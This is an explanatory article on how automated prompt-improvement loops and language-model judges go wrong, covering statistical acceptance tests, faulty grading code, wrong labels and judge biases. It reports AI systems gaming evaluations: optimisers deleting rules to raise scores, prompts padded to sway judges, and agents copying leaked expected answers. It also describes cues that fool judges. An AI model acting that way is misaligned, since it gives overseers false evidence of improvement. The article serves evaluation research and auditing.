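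ZayxShawn suggests using more cases when small gains matter, but more cases tend to increase the wealth only if the candidate wins more than 63% of the discordant pairs, because one loss cancels about 1.7 wins. A candidate that wins 60% of them is better, yet its wealth will usually keep shrinking as cases are added. With a smaller bet, where a win multiplied the wealth by 1.2 and a loss by 0.8, the same candidate would typically reach 20 after about 150 discordant pairs.

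A stricter acceptance rule can lose more by rejecting real improvements than it gains by rejecting false ones. Hu and Tang compared the greedy rule with several stricter rules over complete runs, and none of the stricter rules reliably produced better instructions. On the question-sorting task with 16 items, the instructions produced using a standard paired test with a 5% limit scored 7.4 points lower than those from the greedy rule for one model and 12.3 points lower for another. A team should therefore adopt a stricter rule mainly to trust the changes it accepts, and should use enough cases for the rule to detect real improvements.

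### From one candidate to a whole run

PACE's 5% limit applies to each candidate separately. If all 60 support prompts were equal to their incumbents, the test could accept up to three of them on average, and the chance of at least one false accept could reach 95%.

Even the limit for a single candidate depends on conditions that many loops break. Hu and Tang point out that it no longer holds if the loop picks the best of several drafts before testing or reuses the same cases in later rounds. A proposer that has seen earlier results can write a candidate that suits those cases and may win more than half of the discordant pairs without being better in general.

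*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents REUSE, a method that limits the chance of any false accept during a run. The proposer learns only whether the loop accepted each candidate, not the scores. The development set can then influence later candidates only through the sequence of verdicts, and the number of possible sequences is finite. REUSE divides the 5% among all the comparisons these sequences could lead to.

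REUSE gives each comparison a very small share of the allowed error. In a loop with one candidate per round, two acceptances could have occurred in 36 different ways by the start of round 10. REUSE then allows the next comparison an error rate of about one in a million. A candidate would need at least 20 straight wins, compared with eight under PACE, so REUSE is practical only with a large evaluation set.

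Sun and colleagues tried it on a loop that improved a program for classifying types of forest cover. A language model proposed up to eight changes in each of 200 rounds, and the loop used the same 2,000 evaluation cases in every round. The table shows the results of 30 runs, checked on 50,000 other cases.

| Acceptance rule | Average acceptances per run | False accepts in all 30 runs | Real gain (percentage points) |
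|---|---|---|---|
| Best candidate, if it beats the incumbent | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 |
| Paired test at 5% for each candidate, similar to PACE | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 |
| 5% divided equally among all possible tests | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 |

About a fifth of the greedy rule's acceptances were false, but its final program was as good as the one from REUSE, evidently because the real improvements made up for the mistakes. Even with eight candidates to choose from, the greedy rule accepted a change in only 13 of 200 rounds, which again shows that acceptance is rare when the set of cases is reused.

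*Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents BranchCert, a method that tests a whole batch of drafts under a single error limit. It returns a candidate that meets the required improvement, reports that none does, or leaves the round undecided if the budget runs out. The rounds of a run can also share one overall limit. In six recorded loops where a model rewrote its own prompt, BranchCert decided every round correctly after reading an average of 19.4% of the scores. Its guarantee covers only the fixed set of tasks used in the loop. It protects a team that reads only some of the scores from choosing the wrong winner on those tasks, but the team could still choose a prompt that has become fitted to them.

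### Older remedies for reused test data

Reusing test data can make a useless predictor look accurate, a problem statisticians studied well before these loops existed. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated it in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, using 10,000 random variables and labels assigned by coin flip, so no method could predict the labels better than 50% of the time. Their procedure kept the variables that seemed to match the labels in both a training set and a holdout set (cases reserved for checking results), then combined 500 of them into one predictor. The predictor appeared to be more than 63% accurate on the same holdout set.

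The remedy, Thresholdout, restricts what the analyst can learn from the holdout set. It compares a result's score on the training set with its score on the holdout set. If the two are close, it returns only the training score. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout score with a little random noise added. It can do this a fixed number of times, after which it stops returning scores. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false accuracy. A prompt loop could use the method by letting the proposer work freely with one set of messages and sending every check on a second set through Thresholdout.

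Blum and Hardt addressed a similar problem with public leaderboards, where competitors can submit many entries and learn from each score. Their method, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the competitor's previous best by a margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. In the practical version, the margin is one standard error of the difference between the two entries. With that margin, an entry only as good as the previous best would be accepted about 15% of the time in a single test. They call the margin a rule of thumb because it doesn't correct for repeated tests.

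"The Ladder: A Reliable Leaderboard for Machine Learning Competitions" tests its leaderboard, the Ladder, against a simple attack in which the attacker submits random answers, keeps the sets that happen to score well, and combines them by majority vote. An ordinary leaderboard shows the combined answers improving steadily, although they are no better than guessing on new data. Under the Ladder, the false gain stayed small because few random entries beat the previous best score.

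Reused test data sometimes do less harm than theory predicts. Blum and Hardt suggest this may be because people who check only whether a new entry is well above the previous best are in effect using the Ladder. A greedy loop that stores its best score does nearly the same, but it does not require the improvement to exceed a margin. Many loops also show the proposer the cases on which the incumbent failed, which reveals far more about the development set than a single score does.

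### When an equal candidate wins more than half

All these methods treat each score as correct and guard only against luck. PACE assumes that an equally good candidate wins half of the disputed cases. That was reasonable in ZayxShawn's experiments, where the harness compared each answer with a known solution, but it fails if a language-model judge favours candidates.

Suppose the judge prefers the candidate's reply on 80% of disputed messages, even though the replies are equally good. The wealth would typically reach 20 after about 16 disputed messages, and the loop would accept a worthless change on what looks like strong statistical evidence. Adding more messages would make that evidence look stronger.

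A weaker bias would have the same effect more slowly. If the harness always put the candidate in the position that Norman and colleagues' small judge favoured, an equally good candidate would win about 69% of disputed messages and typically pass the test after about 46 of them. REUSE has the same weakness because it also assumes that a candidate that is no better wins at most half of the disputed cases. So adding either test to the support loop would not settle whether its 58 accepted prompts are better.

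## Faults in the grading code, the metric and the reference labels

The grading code can give the candidate an unfair advantage by recording the judge's rejections as successes. Suppose a judge labels each answer CORRECT or INCORRECT, and the code searches the judge's text for "CORRECT". Because "INCORRECT" contains "CORRECT", the code would count every rejection as an approval and report an accuracy of 100%. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a study of how small language models respond to users who disagree with them, had both labels among its judge's verdicts and matched whole words only, which prevents this mistake. A team can also catch it by counting each type of verdict before looking at the average, since a total absence of rejections would stand out.

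Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes eleven failures from several months of running prompt-rewriting loops in production. The loops used ten evaluation suites, of which two covered free-form contract work, seven covered compliance policy and one covered code quality. Wahi sorts the failures into four classes: biased judging, such as high marks for dangerous code; faults in the harness or metric; wrong reference labels; and reward hacking, such as prompts stuffed with words that raise the judge's scores.

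This field report can show that such faults happen, but not how often. Most suites had fewer than 20 cases, so one case could move a score by more than five points. Each pass rate comes from a single run, all the models belong to one family, and Wahi could not release the systems for others to test. In the code-quality suite, engineers rated only 15 of the 54 code directories, and a model tuned to match their ratings rated the rest.

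### Scores for output that nobody could read

In Wahi's clearest example, a loop was improving the prompt that told a judge model how to rate code from 1 to 5. The loop kept whichever prompt brought the ratings closest to the reference ratings. One candidate replaced the rubric with a placeholder. Without criteria, the model wrote prose that contained none of the expected ratings, and the harness recorded each missing rating as a 3. The mean error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the loop kept the prompt without a rubric.

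Giving every program the same score can produce a lower mean error than a real judge does, because scores near the middle tend to have small errors. Suppose engineers rate four programs 2, 3, 3 and 4, and a generous judge rates them 4, 4, 5 and 5. The judge never places a worse program above a better one, but its mean error is 1.5. Scoring every program 3 gives a mean error of only 0.5, even though that score contains no information about any of them.

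Accepting one such winner can let in many more, because Wahi's main loop keeps any change that does not lower the pass rate. Every later candidate that also produced only 3s would tie and be accepted. Wahi credits a human audit with catching the empty prompt, but the same report lists the incident among the rejections made by automatic checks, so it is unclear what would stop a second one.

*Same Outputs, Different Scores* (Hasan and Lwowski, 2026) measured how much these rules matter by taking the official scoring code of eight published benchmarks and changing only the scoring rule, using the same answers from five open models that read images and text. On MMAD, a test of industrial inspection, one question asked whether a part was defective. A model replied "The object is a nail." The scorer chose the option with the most similar spelling, which was "Yes", and marked the reply correct.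 People who read 110 unclear replies found that the model had chosen an option in 23% of them, but the scorer had marked 72% correct.

The table shows how far the score for one fixed set of answers can move.

| Model and benchmark | Rule A | Score | Rule B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral-12B, MMAD | Unreadable answer becomes the closest option | 65.6% | Unreadable answer is wrong | 44.4% |
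| Llama-3.2-11B, MMAD | Unreadable answer becomes the closest option | 74.1% | Unreadable answer is wrong | 52.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, MMAD | Take the first option letter in the text | 68.9% | Take the last option letter | 78.4% |
| Llama-3.2-11B, ScienceQA | Accept "The answer is X." only | 44.8% | Also accept "The answer is (X)." | 74.3% |

The damage comes from the score that the grading code invents when it can't read an answer. On another benchmark, MathVision, the scorer could not read 54 to 69% of the answers, but it counted them all as wrong, so the fallback added nothing to any score. That rule would also mark some correct answers wrong, since 17% of the unclear MMAD replies gave the right answer in words. It is better for a harness to record "unreadable" as a separate result and ask the judge again.

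The harness in the support loop could have mishandled unreadable marks in several ways. If it entered a 10 for each one and the readable marks still averaged 6.1, two-thirds of all marks would have to be these default 10s for the mean to reach 8.7. If it dropped those messages from the average, the mean would rise whenever the worst replies were the ones with unreadable marks. For example, if the dropped messages made up a quarter of the total and their marks would have averaged 2, the mean would rise from 6.1 to about 7.5. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, found this second fault in the official scorer of ConditionalQA, a question-answering benchmark, which skips any question that has no prediction.

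A loop that compares replies is more vulnerable. Suppose a third of the verdicts are unreadable, the harness counts them as wins for the candidate, and the two prompts are equally good. The candidate then wins on two-thirds of the messages on average. With 36 messages per round, it wins the majority in about 97% of rounds, which matches the support loop's acceptance rate.

Plotting the number of parse failures and default scores for every version, by round, can reveal these faults. A single broken candidate produces a jump, while a climb as steady as the support loop's would require the share of defaults or dropped messages to grow gradually, for instance because longer replies push the judge past its output limit. A count of zero doesn't rule out a fault. The Qwen model in the table always gave a readable answer, but its score still depended on which letter the code picked up. *When the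 Ruler is Broken* (2026), on the grading of security logs, points out that scripts with such faults still finish normally and report a score, so somebody has to compare the raw outputs with what the parser expects. Reading a dozen raw judge outputs for each recent winner takes a few minutes.

### Correct work that scores zero

The same code can reject good candidates. In one of Wahi's loops, a new prompt asked for a list of findings instead of a single record. The findings were correct, but the scoring script could not handle a list and crashed. Depending on the harness, such a crash either halts the run or scores the candidate 0%, which causes the loop to discard it.

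Another of Wahi's metrics compared the passage an agent quoted from a contract with the passage a human reviewer had marked. It divided the number of words the two passages shared by the number of words that appeared in either, and a score below 0.5 failed. If the reviewer marked 40 words and the agent quoted only the 18 that mattered, the score would be 18/40, or 0.45, and the agent would fail for leaving out boilerplate.

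Xiao and Cai found that the scorer for the tax questions in LegalBench, a collection of legal tasks, deleted decimal points before reading a number. An answer of $259,487.13 became 25,948,713 and was marked wrong against the reference answer of $259,487. Keeping the decimal point raised the share of accepted answers by more than 80 percentage points for each of three models.

Faulty tests can survive expert review. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 programming problems in that expert-reviewed benchmark. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function name that was missing from the task description. The audit covered only problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently, so the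 rate is weak evidence about the other 362.

In a loop, these faults waste good candidates and also let others score higher without giving better answers. Llama's ScienceQA score would rise by up to 29.5 points if a new prompt told it to leave out the parentheses. The loop would accept that prompt even though the model would be no better at science. A large gain from a change that mentions only format is therefore a reason to recheck the old version's failures. If those answers were already right, the candidate has only corrected the score.

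### Wrong reference labels

Even a judge that accurately compares outputs with a reference answer will grade them wrongly if that answer is wrong. In one of Wahi's compliance loops, a program converted reviewers' feedback into labels by searching each record for a particular piece of text. If the text was missing, it labelled the contract clause compliant, even when the reviewer's comment described a violation.

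One agreement was labelled "compliant" although it lacked tax clauses that the law of its jurisdiction required. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, and the judge counted the report as a false alarm. To fix this supposed error, the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt. The score went up because the agent had stopped reporting a real fault. A support loop could go wrong in the same way if its reference replies still quoted last year's refund period.

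This fault shows up in the cases that changed from fail to pass. For each large gain, a team can list those cases and compare each label with the original human comment. In Wahi's example, the comment contradicted the label. The team should check accepted edits that delete a rule especially carefully. In a suite of 17 cases, one wrong label changes the score by about six points, which is enough to decide a round.

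Other checks can start without new human judgments. Sorting the cases by input reveals identical questions with different answers. Xiao and Cai found 279 such groups in PolicyGuardBench, a test of whether an agent's actions broke a policy. Rerunning the rules that produced the labels can also help if the rules are right. In RuleArena, a benchmark that includes tax calculations, the reference program failed to replace negative amounts with zero as instructed, and correcting this changed 27 of 300 answers.

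A team with results from several models can also look for cases where the models agree with one another but not with the label. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, flagged every question on which at least half the models gave the same "wrong" answer. An automated verifier then found the label wrong for 23.8% of the flagged questions it checked and right for 65.4%. A reviewer can use such flags to decide which labels to check first, but changing the labels to match the majority would have introduced far more errors than it removed. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports better precision from a statistical method developed for exams, which estimates question difficulty and test-taker ability together. Of the items it flagged, 81% had wrong or debatable labels, compared with 3% of the rest.

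### What a single score leaves out

Even with sound code and correct labels, an average can rise while part of the system breaks. In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026) asked an agent to improve the part of an ecosystem model that predicts how much land burns. The model predicted too much fire in several regions that rarely burn, and the obvious remedy was to add a term that lowered the predictions. But that term could also lower predictions in boreal forests, which do burn.

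The agent produced two versions of such a change, an aggressive one with a global score of 0.6774 and a gentler one with 0.6767. In a boreal region, the aggressive version lowered the score by 0.086 and the gentler one by only 0.004. A separate monitoring program compared the regional results and chose the gentler version, while a greedy rule would have chosen the aggressive one. Srinivasan and Paragiri present this as one clean instance. The difference in global score was within noise, so it was no real reason to prefer the aggressive version, but the global score also didn't reveal the regional harm.

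The same mistake could occur in the support loop with refunds. Suppose 2 of its 36 messages concern refunds, and a new prompt lowers the marks on those by 4 points each while raising the other 34 by 0.3 each. The mean rises by 0.06, more than the run's average step of 0.045, so the loop would accept the prompt even though its refund answers got much worse.

Breaking the score down by message type requires no new grading, but scores for small groups are noisy. If chance moves each mark by about 1.5 points, the difference between two prompts' average marks on two refund messages also varies by about 1.5 points. That is enough to hide a 1-point drop, though not a 4-point one. Message types where mistakes are serious therefore need more test cases than their share of the traffic would give them.

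A metric's counting rule can also hide damage. Fetanat (2026), in *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, repeated an evaluation of coding models in which a problem counted as solved if a judge approved at least one of 32 attempts. For one model, the share of answers that were not valid Python had risen from 0.42% to 66.9%, for reasons Fetanat could not determine, yet its score fell only from 96.7% to 94.0%. This was partly because the judge approved 61% of the invalid answers, but the counting rule also hid much of the difference. When the judge scored one attempt per problem, the damaged model was 16 points behind an undamaged one, but with 128 attempts the gap was only 0.7 points. Python's own syntax check detected the invalid answers without running the code.

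Some scorers check only the part of a task that is easy to match. In a budgeting task from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of simulated office work, an agent must tell managers what their equipment costs and whether the budget covers it. Xiao and Cai sent replies with the right totals but the wrong conclusions about the budget, and the scorer gave them full credit. Submitting a few deliberately wrong replies like these is a quick way to find out what a scorer doesn't check.

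### Leaked answers and cases that no honest system can pass

Sometimes the system under test can see the answers. In Wahi's early runs, agents had access to stored results from previous evaluations, and some of them used the expected answers they found there. On one contract suite, the system scored 47 out of 47 in the affected run and 32 out of 47 (68.1%) in a clean environment. Across six suites, the affected runs all scored 100%, while the clean scores ranged from 35.3% to 88.9%. In the clean runs, the agents also had no file tools, and some cases timed out as a result, so leaked answers may not account for the whole difference.

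A mistake in one of the 47 cases exposed the agents. The case required them to report an ordinary full stop as a fatal contract violation, and the affected runs did so, although no honest reading of the contract leads to that answer. Wahi now adds such cases on purpose and calls them canaries, after the security practice of planting a fake password that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. A perfect score on a suite with a canary triggers an investigation, however the agent got the answers.

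Wrong labels can unintentionally reveal that a model has seen a benchmark's answers. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) estimates that about 10.5% of the labels in a widely used collection of scanned documents are wrong. A classifier that always named the right category would therefore score about 89.5%. One that scores 98.8% must be reproducing most of the errors, possibly because about 35% of the test pages have near-copies in the training data. OpenAI first suspected that its models had seen the answers to its programming benchmark when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible.

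Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built unpassable cases for *ImpossibleBench* by altering software tests to contradict the written task. For one set of tasks, they ran each altered test on the known correct solution and on a submission that changed nothing, both of which should fail. At least one of the two passed 8.8% of the tests with one altered value and 3.4% of the tests with an added contradiction, so a case meant to be unpassable needs to be checked before anyone relies on it.

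*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) proposes a different kind of canary, a random value hidden somewhere a system has no legitimate reason to access. If the value appears in an answer, the system has accessed something it should not have. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) warns that passing a canary is a warning sign, not proof of cheating, since a coincidence or an unrelated bug can have the same effect. A system that copies answers selectively might also avoid the canary. Wahi advises reporting canary results separately, because including them in the main score would reward the loop for passing canaries.

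The support team could plant a customer message whose grading criteria require the reply to quote a reference code that appears nowhere in the assistant's material, so every honest reply should fail. If the harness records a high mark, the team should first check whether the reply contains the code, which would mean that the answers had leaked. If it does not, the team can read the judge's raw output to see whether the judge gave a low mark that the harness misread or approved the reply.

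## Why language-model judges say yes too often

Even when the harness is sound and the labels are correct, a bad reply can score well because the judge approves it. Many language-model judges err mostly toward approval, accepting nearly all good work and much of the bad. This tendency is called leniency, and it shows up as a high true positive rate (TPR) and a low true negative rate (TNR).

A lenient judge's errors all raise the score, so averaging over many messages does not remove them. Averaging does help with a noisy judge, which marks some replies too high and others too low, because those errors tend to cancel.

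A judge can have high accuracy and still be too lenient. If 90% of replies are good, a judge that accepts 98% of the good replies and rejects only 20% of the bad ones is right about 90% of the time. A judge that accepts 80% of the good replies and rejects 80% of the bad ones is right only 80% of the time, although it catches four times as many bad replies.

### Saying yes when in doubt

One explanation is that a judge says yes when it is unsure. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, had eleven language models mark answers to 400 trivia questions, with the reference answers in front of them. They described each judge with two numbers. The judge reaches the right verdict with probability P_c. Otherwise it says "correct" with a fixed probability P_+, however good or bad the answer is. This gives

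TPR = P_c + (1 − P_c)·P_+

TNR = P_c + (1 − P_c)·(1 − P_+).

An unbiased guesser would have a P_+ of 0.5. The estimates were 0.69 for GPT-4, 0.90 for Llama 3 70B and 0.99 for Llama 2 70B. The estimate for JudgeLM, a model trained specifically for judging, was 0.19, which means it was strict when in doubt.

In this model, leniency lowers the TNR more when the judge is unsure more often. GPT-4 had a P_c of 0.87, which implies a TNR of about 91%. Llama 2 70B had a P_c of 0.66 and said yes in almost all the remaining cases, which implies a TNR of 66%.

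Answers that were nearly right were the hardest to judge. GPT-4 caught 98% of the answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 34% of those that were too vague, such as a list of Tudor monarchs that gave "Edward" without a number. A support reply that explains the refund policy but leaves out the deadline has a similar fault.

### Fourteen judges that rarely objected

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) measured leniency on a harder task with no answer key. They asked 14 language models to write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Each model then judged every model's feedback, item by item, as valid or invalid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models, about 6,000 items, and counted an item as invalid if it made a wrong suggestion or referred to code that wasn't in the program.

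Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but typically rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. In Thakur and colleagues' model, a judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would determine the right verdict in only 21% of cases and say yes in 95% of the rest. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the largest share of invalid feedback (53.5%) but also accepted the smallest share of valid feedback (83.8%).

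High accuracy hid the problem, because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. On such data, a judge that accepted 96% of valid feedback and rejected only 25% of invalid feedback would be right 91% of the time, slightly less often than a program that approved everything, which would be right 92.5% of the time.

One of the three remedies Jain and colleagues tried was a majority vote of all 14 judges, which rejected only 19.2% of the invalid feedback because most of the judges were lenient. Another let any four judges veto an item, which raised the TNR to 30.9%, with a TPR of 95.5%. This still accepted more than two-thirds of the invalid feedback, and they needed human labels to find that four was the best number.

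The third remedy estimates how lenient each judge is and corrects for it. It uses the same equation as the acceptance rate, with g, the share of a model's feedback that is valid, in place of q. With 14 writers and 14 judges, there are 196 observed approval rates and 42 unknowns. The approval rates alone can't separate good feedback from lenient judging, and without human labels the largest error in estimating g was 15.8 percentage points. With labels for five of the six writers, the average largest error on the remaining one fell to 1.2 points.

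This correction estimates how much of the feedback is valid, but it doesn't identify the invalid items, so it can't serve as a gate by itself. It also assumes that a judge's TPR and TNR are the same for every feedback writer. Labelling the feedback from five writers, roughly 900 to 1,200 items each, took about 200 hours of human work.

These judges assessed individual outputs, not whether a new version of a system was better than the old one, so we can't assume the support judge has the same TNR on candidates. Even the newest of them, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are well behind the models available now.

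### Whether newer models are stricter

Some newer models are much stricter, but they reject a lot of good work. *RAILS* (2026) tested nine judges on whether to approve work by AI agents in commercial transactions. GPT-5.5 and three Claude models (Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5) approved none of the agents' defective reports on their own work, but approved only 42 to 50% of the legitimate work. Every judge that approved more than 70% of the legitimate work also approved 43 to 97% of the defective reports. The test had only 48 scenarios, so a judge that made no false approvals could still make some in longer use.

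If those rates carried over to whole candidates, each of the four strict judges would be unlikely to accept 58 of 60 support prompts. A judge with a TPR of 50% would accept about 30 of them even if all 60 were real improvements.

In a larger test, *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) had 27 models judge the records of 1,019 attempts by AI agents to complete tasks on a computer or phone. People had labelled 57% of the attempts as failures, so a judge could not score well by approving everything. The judges still accepted failures far more often than they rejected successes, especially when the agent had declared the task complete. On 284 hard cases, mostly ones the human annotators had first disagreed on, the best judge was right less than 70% of the time and the average was 52%.

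The direction of error also varies between models. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of judgments about human rights, Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they wrongly reported them, while ChatGPT did the opposite. In *SLMJury* (2026), 60 to 65% of the three best small judges' errors were approvals of wrong answers. These error counts are weaker evidence than a TNR because they also depend on how many bad items the test contains. A team therefore can't assume that its judge is lenient or that a newer one will be strict.

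### Seeing a defect and praising it

A judge can also say yes because it mistakes a fault for a strength. In one of Wahi's code reviews, a service kept reserving memory in a busy loop without releasing it, which would eventually make it crash. The judge praised the code's conventional style and gave it 4 out of 5 for robustness, while a human expert gave it 1.

Another program contained live passwords and silently discarded all errors when reading data. The judge gave it 4 out of 5 and described the error handling as "defensive". The judge had examined the relevant code but treated the defect as a strength, so telling it to look more carefully would probably not have helped. When Wahi tightened the scoring instructions to reduce leniency, exact agreement with the reference ratings fell from 46.3% to 44.4%, a difference of one code directory out of 54.

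The same kind of mistake can make a judge too harsh. In a contract review, an agent correctly reported an illegal three-year term with automatic renewal. The judge failed the agent for not mentioning a stray semicolon.

A judge of customer-support replies could make the same mistake. If it treats a firm refund promise as good service, it will give a high score to a reply that breaks company policy, even if it detects the promise.

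### What could favour the newer version

The support judge marks replies from both prompts, so ordinary leniency raises both averages and doesn't necessarily favour the candidate. But leniency also reduces how much the score drops when replies get worse. If the share of good replies falls by 10 percentage points, the share that the judge approves falls by 10 × (TPR + TNR − 1) points. For a judge that approves 96% of good replies (TPR) and rejects 25% of bad ones (TNR), that is only 2.1 points, which a slightly warmer tone could offset.

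A loop is more exposed to this bias when the judge gives a direct yes-or-no verdict on whether a change is an improvement. There is no second score to compare, so a judge that defaults to yes when uncertain will accept most changes.

When a judge compares two versions in a loop and accepts nearly every change, something must be repeatedly helping the new version. One possibility is that the harness always shows the new version in the same position, first or second, and the judge favors that position. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, measured how often swapping two answers changed the verdict, beyond the changes that occurred when they repeated the question without swapping. The rate was 37% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21% for GPT-4o, both older models, but at most 6% for five language models from 2026.

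Typed decision models are a cheaper kind of judge that returns a probability for each permitted answer without writing any text. All eight that Lukassen and colleagues tested still had a position bias, despite instructions to ignore the order. The bias reached 24% in one model.

Labelling the candidate as new can also help it. *The Silent Judge* (2025) tested this by labelling one answer as new, from 2025, and the other as old, from 1950, then switching the labels. On factual questions, the switch changed how often GPT-4o chose a given answer by 30 percentage points, and how often Gemini did by 16. On creative writing, the changes were 16 points for GPT-4o and 4 for Gemini. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) also found a preference for answers labelled as recent. The judges rarely mentioned the label in their explanations, so reading the explanations would usually not reveal the bias.

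The table shows what these effects could do to a loop that compares 36 pairs of replies per round and accepts the candidate if it wins more than half. It assumes the two prompts are equally good, the messages are independent, and the bias always helps the candidate.

| What helps the candidate | Size of the effect | Candidate's win rate per message | Share of rounds it wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 50% | 43% |
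| Fixed slot, language models from 2026 | at most 6 | at most 53% | at most 58% |
| Fixed slot, most affected typed decision model | 24 | 62% | 90% |
| Fixed slot, more affected of the two older models | 37 | 68.5% | 98% |
| "New" label, GPT-4o, factual questions | 30 | 65% | 95% |
| "New" label, Gemini, creative writing | 4 | 52% | 53% |

With an older judge, a fixed slot or a label could produce an acceptance rate like the support loop's without any real improvement. A fixed slot is a poor explanation when the judge is a current language model, and it cannot apply to the support judge, which receives one reply at a time. That judge could still receive a label if the harness includes the prompt's version number, but version numbers 11 and 12 contrast far less than the years 1950 and 2025.

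Describing a candidate as a revision may have a similar effect. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed a worse answer second and inserted "wait, wait, wait...let me think about it" before it to make it look like a reconsidered version of the first. This reversed 7 to 34% of previously correct verdicts, depending on the model, with rates of 8.5% for o4-mini and 11.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some of these reversals may be chance, since Lukassen and colleagues saw 2026 language models change 2 to 9% of their verdicts on one set of questions when given the same prompt twice.

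The proposer's own rationale, such as "this version fixes the unclear refund answers," probably influences the judge more than a version number does, because it describes the improvement to look for. None of these studies tested such notes in a prompt-rewriting loop, but the judges in *OSReward* relied more on the agent's account of what it had done than on the screenshots. Other unsupported claims have mixed effects. Lukassen and colleagues found that claiming most people preferred one answer biased five of the eight typed decision models but none of the 2026 language models.

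The support team can check for all of these cues by reading the exact text that the harness sends to the judge. The team can then remove any version label, proposer's notes or run history and grade the same replies again.

### A judge from the same family as the proposer

A judge may favour text written by itself or by a related model. Earlier studies found this self-preference when models judged the quality of open-ended writing. Guey and Bougault (2026) looked for it in decisions that a program could check, in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*. Models wrote drafts that broke a simple instruction, such as to write entirely in capitals. The program then confirmed that a small edit fixed the fault without breaking another instruction. The model that wrote the draft and a model from another family each decided whether to accept the edit.

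Across 85 drafts from four mid-tier models, the models rejected 15.3% of good edits to their own drafts and 20.4% of good edits to other models' drafts. If models defended their own writing, the first rate should have been higher. The difference was −5.1 percentage points (95% interval −12.9 to +2.7), so the test found no detectable self-preference. Guey and Bougault caution that the test could have missed an effect smaller than about 13 points, and that stronger models or less clear-cut tasks might give different results.

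The test covered only good edits, so it measured whether authors reject valid corrections. However, a team with a 97% acceptance rate needs to know whether the judge approves bad changes.

Self-preference is also a weak explanation for a long run of acceptances. It could help the proposer's first candidate beat a prompt written by a person. Once the loop accepts that candidate, the proposer has also written the incumbent, so the preference should help both prompts about equally. In the support loop, the same assistant also writes the replies under both prompts. A shared model family is more dangerous if the judge and the proposer are wrong about the same things, because the judge will then miss the proposer's usual mistakes.

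### Why adding judges helps so little

Using several judges helps less when they miss the same faults. In Jain and colleagues' study, about a quarter of the invalid feedback items got past all 14 judges. If each judge had caught 25% of the invalid items and their mistakes had been independent, only about 2% would have got past all of them. No voting rule can catch an item that every judge misses, even a rule that lets a single judge veto a change.

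Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this loss of independence with nine judges from seven model families. The task was to decide how one sentence relates to another, for example whether it contradicts it, and the reference for each pair was the majority answer of 100 people. If k judges make errors with an average correlation of φ, their votes contain about as much information as

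n = k / (1 + (k − 1)·φ)

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes. As k grows, n approaches 1/φ, which means that even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only about 2.6 votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%.

When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Standard methods for giving better judges more weight closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voting.

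Combining judges from different model families helps somewhat. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product data, found an average error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. The 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Their combined verdict was still better than any single judge's, so a panel can be useful even when its judges' errors are correlated.

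Asking the same model repeatedly adds even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports error correlations of 0.944 to 0.972 between repeated votes by Qwen3 models on a difficult set of comparisons. By Kohli's formula, five such votes are equivalent to about 1.05 independent votes. For MiniMax models, the correlations were 0.664 to 0.706, making five votes equivalent to about 1.3. The smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. That model did worse than guessing, so independent votes would not have helped it either. Juries that mixed model families also did worse than independent judges would have.

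For the support loop, adding a second judge from another model family would help the team more than getting ten more verdicts from the first. But if both judges approve a candidate, their agreement is much weaker evidence than two independent approvals, and both may have missed the same broken refund answer.

### When a lenient judge leads to better prompts

Replacing a lenient judge with a strict one can also make the loop's results worse. In *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026) improved prompts for answering Swiss law-exam questions, using feedback from a lenient judge, Qwen3-32B, in one set of runs and a stricter one, DeepSeek-V3, in the other. After six rounds, they tested the prompts on 2,541 new questions and had each judge score the prompts developed with the other.

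The table gives the gains over the original prompt, in percentage points.

| Model answering the questions | Developed with lenient judge, scored by strict | Developed with strict judge, scored by strict | Developed with strict judge, scored by lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 7.17 | 3.40 | 2.31 |
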